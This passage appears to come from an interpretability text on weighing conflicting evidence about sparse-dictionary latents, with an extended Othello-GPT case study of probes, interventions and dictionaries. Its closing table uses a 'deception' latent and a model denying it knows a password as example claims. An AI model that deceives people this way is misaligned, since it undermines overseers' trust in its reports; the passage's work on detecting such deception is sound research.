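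Stegenga's example is a dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed it spreads by close contact, because outbreaks rarely extended over long distances and nurses seldom caught it unless they cared closely for a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air. They pointed to a passenger who had infected many others on a grounded aeroplane, to experiments in the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and to mathematical models of sneezes. The two groups had no agreed way to weigh an outbreak pattern against a model of droplets. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, since the variety of evidence causes the difficulty.

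Tests of a latent give results on different scales. A researcher might have a cosine similarity of 0.75 between seeds, a probe with an AUC of 0.94 and a patch that works 54% of the time. She can put these on one scale by estimating how much more often genuine latents achieve each result than artefacts do, as in the calculation above. She can use random baselines to estimate the rate for some artefacts, but the rate for genuine latents is harder to get because it requires concepts that the model is already known to represent. The calculation is therefore better for checking how much a verdict depends on its assumptions than for producing a probability to publish.

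Stegenga draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that no rule for combining evidence can meet certain reasonable conditions. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that combining evidence differs in relevant ways from combining votes. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) also responds to Stegenga, defending robustness as an aim of inquiry. On that view, researchers who find conflicting results have a reason to look for the cause, even if they can't yet calculate an overall level of support.

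### Three patterns of conflict

For latents, many apparent conflicts disappear once the researcher separates the four strengths of claim set out earlier. Three patterns are worth knowing:

| Pattern | Can a probe decode the concept? | Does it have its own direction or latent? | Does the model use it? | Is it one of the model's own units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but unused | Yes | Yes | Not in the tasks tested | Unsupported |
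| Used but unstable | Yes | Perhaps a direction or plane, but no reliable latent | Yes | Not this latent |
| Decodable but absent from the dictionary | Yes | No single latent, though perhaps a direction | Unknown until someone intervenes | Unknown |

A latent can be stable but unused, meaning that it reappears in every dictionary and matches a probe, but exchanging its value doesn't change the model's behaviour. Before accepting this result, the researcher should check that the model didn't compensate through a backup pathway, that the layer was suitable and that the change was large enough. If the result holds, she can still use the latent to monitor the concept, but she can't claim that it explains the model's behaviour on the tasks she tested. The result doesn't extend to other tasks, since a model may use a direction in one task and not in another, as Claude did with "Spanish".

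Sometimes exchanging a latent's value changes the answer selectively, but dictionaries trained with other seeds don't contain that latent. The intervention is still good evidence that the model uses the direction, because its result doesn't depend on whether another dictionary would contain the same direction. But the researcher can't claim that the latent is a natural unit. In the earlier example of hue, "red" and "yellow" latents from different runs might both work because the model uses the whole plane. To check, the researcher can exchange the activation's component in the plane spanned by the second run's latents. If this has the same effect, she should make the claim about the plane. If it has no effect, the original direction may have worked through a dormant pathway.

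**Decodable but absent from the dictionary.** When a probe detects the concept on new examples, including near-misses, but no single latent does, the claim that the concept is decodable is still supported. Absorption, splitting or information lost by the dictionary could each explain the missing latent, so the researcher should next look for a group of latents that together track the concept, and intervene along the probe's direction. If the intervention has the predicted effect, it supports the claim that the network uses the concept, even without a matching latent.

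### Decoding the board in Othello-GPT

In board games, researchers know the correct value of the concept for every input. Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The current board can be worked out from the list of moves, but the list doesn't show each disc's current colour, because a move can flip discs placed long before.

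Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the names of the squares played and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. When they removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

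Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a probe made from a small neural network misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a random model. Linear probes always misclassified at least 20%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the concept instead of the probe. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% when the labels were "black" and "white".

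The two results are compatible. Let $s$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when

$$s \times t = 1$$

No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ can separate the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, from the two white ones, so a linear probe for black fails even if the model has a perfect linear representation of "mine". A neural network can separate them by computing the product $st$. The conflict therefore came from the researchers' choice of concept.

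Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of about 35% for a linear probe on a random model, but this is a weak baseline because always answering "empty" would score 53%. Li and colleagues' random-model accuracy of about 74% is a stronger baseline, and the trained model still clearly exceeds it.

### Changing the board

Both groups tested whether the model uses this information. They altered the activations so that one square appeared to have a different disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The error is the number of wrongly included moves plus the number of missing ones:

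| Intervention | Average errors | Errors with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards reachable in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe returned the new board, whereas Nanda and colleagues just added the probe's direction at each layer. The baseline is an unmodified model, with no control that adds random vectors of equal length. The missing control matters little here, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of new legal moves.

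*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes slightly too far in taking such interventions to show that the board representation "causally determines the model's outputs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then working out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the full board, and that this became more common as the game went on. Changing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The model probably has more than one way to find a legal move, and the board representation contributes to at least one of them.

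### Dictionaries and other models

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 dictionaries on Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the best latent for each of 128 facts, such as whether a particular square holds a white disc, and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction keeps every latent that identifies some fact with at least 95% precision and uses all of them together to fill in the board. These are the best scores for each method:

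| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a random model | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction score shows that the latents jointly contain most of the board, presumably because many of them respond to particular arrangements of discs. Coverage alone would suggest that the board is largely absent from the dictionaries. The coverage score of 0.52 is modest, since a latent that was always active would score 0.40 for a fact that holds a quarter of the time. A researcher who looked for one latent per square would therefore have rejected a concept that a probe can decode almost perfectly and that the model uses.

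This affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that genuine concepts pass each test 90% of the time. If a concept passes the probe and the intervention but fails the dictionary tests, the original numbers give a 22% probability that it is genuine. That probability rises to 58% if genuine concepts pass the dictionary tests only half the time, because a failure is then much weaker evidence against the concept.

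The evidence from other models is weaker than it first appears. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and learned linear maps between the models' final-layer activations. On random games, the average similarity after mapping ranged from 73% to 97% across model pairs. They consider their results considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work provided.

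However, the comparison used whole activations rather than the representation of each square, and included no untrained models. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and their top prediction was still illegal 24–38% of the time. Their activations might be similar because they predict similar moves, whether or not they represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a more specific result, that a linear probe could decode the board even from a one-layer Othello model.

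### Later challenges and a verdict

The strongest challenge concerns behaviour outside ordinary games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. This model could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. Yet a nonlinear probe could decode about 91% of squares in the championship-trained model that Li and colleagues studied, so high decoding accuracy can coexist with fragile behaviour. Vafa and colleagues did not find these faults in the model trained on random games, so the two versions should be judged separately.

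Cao and colleagues also report that the model trained on random games gives illegal moves a total probability of up to 7.1% near the end of a game. This is consistent with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only cases where the single most probable move is illegal. Probes could also detect which rule a move had broken. They leave causal tests of the probe directions to future work, so for now only the claim about decoding is justified.

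For the model trained on random games, the results support these verdicts:

| Claim about the state of a square | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode it | Very well supported |
| It has its own direction | Well supported for "mine", "yours" and "empty", but not for "black" and "white" |
| The model uses it to choose moves | Well supported, although other routes probably exist late in the game |
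| It is one of the model's own units | Partly supported |

The last verdict is weaker because the evidence is mixed. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that "mine" and "yours" are the model's own categories. But the dictionaries mostly don't isolate single squares, and Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who traced a neuron that helps to flip trapped discs, describe what the model learned as a "bag of heuristics". A collection of local rules could still compute the board, but we would then have less reason to think that the model treats every square the same way.

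### Wording the verdict

The wording should match the strongest claim that survived, and it should name the conditions. For the "deception" latent, it might be one of these:

| What the results support | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A high label score only | "This latent is a candidate for deception." |
| A probe that beats its controls | "Deception can be decoded from layer 20 on short factual answers in English." |
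| A latent that passes near-miss and retraining tests | "This latent tracks deception on these inputs, and reappeared in 18 of 20 retrained dictionaries." |
| Selective exchanges at normal values | "The model uses this latent when it denies knowing a password." |
| Use, and agreement across several lines of evidence about where the concept begins and ends | "Deception is probably one of the model's own categories in these tasks." |
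| A stable latent with no effect | "This latent tracks deception, but we found no sign that the model uses it in the tasks tested." |

A reader can check the verdict only if the report includes:

- every test the researchers ran, including those the latent failed, and how many latents they searched
- which tests they treated as one line of evidence, and the assumption those tests share
- how often random components passed each test, and how often they passed all of them
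- the assumed share of genuine candidates, and the verdict under a less favourable assumption
- each conflict between results, its suspected cause and any experiment that tested that cause
- the stronger claims that the evidence doesn't support
- the result that would make the researchers withdraw the claim
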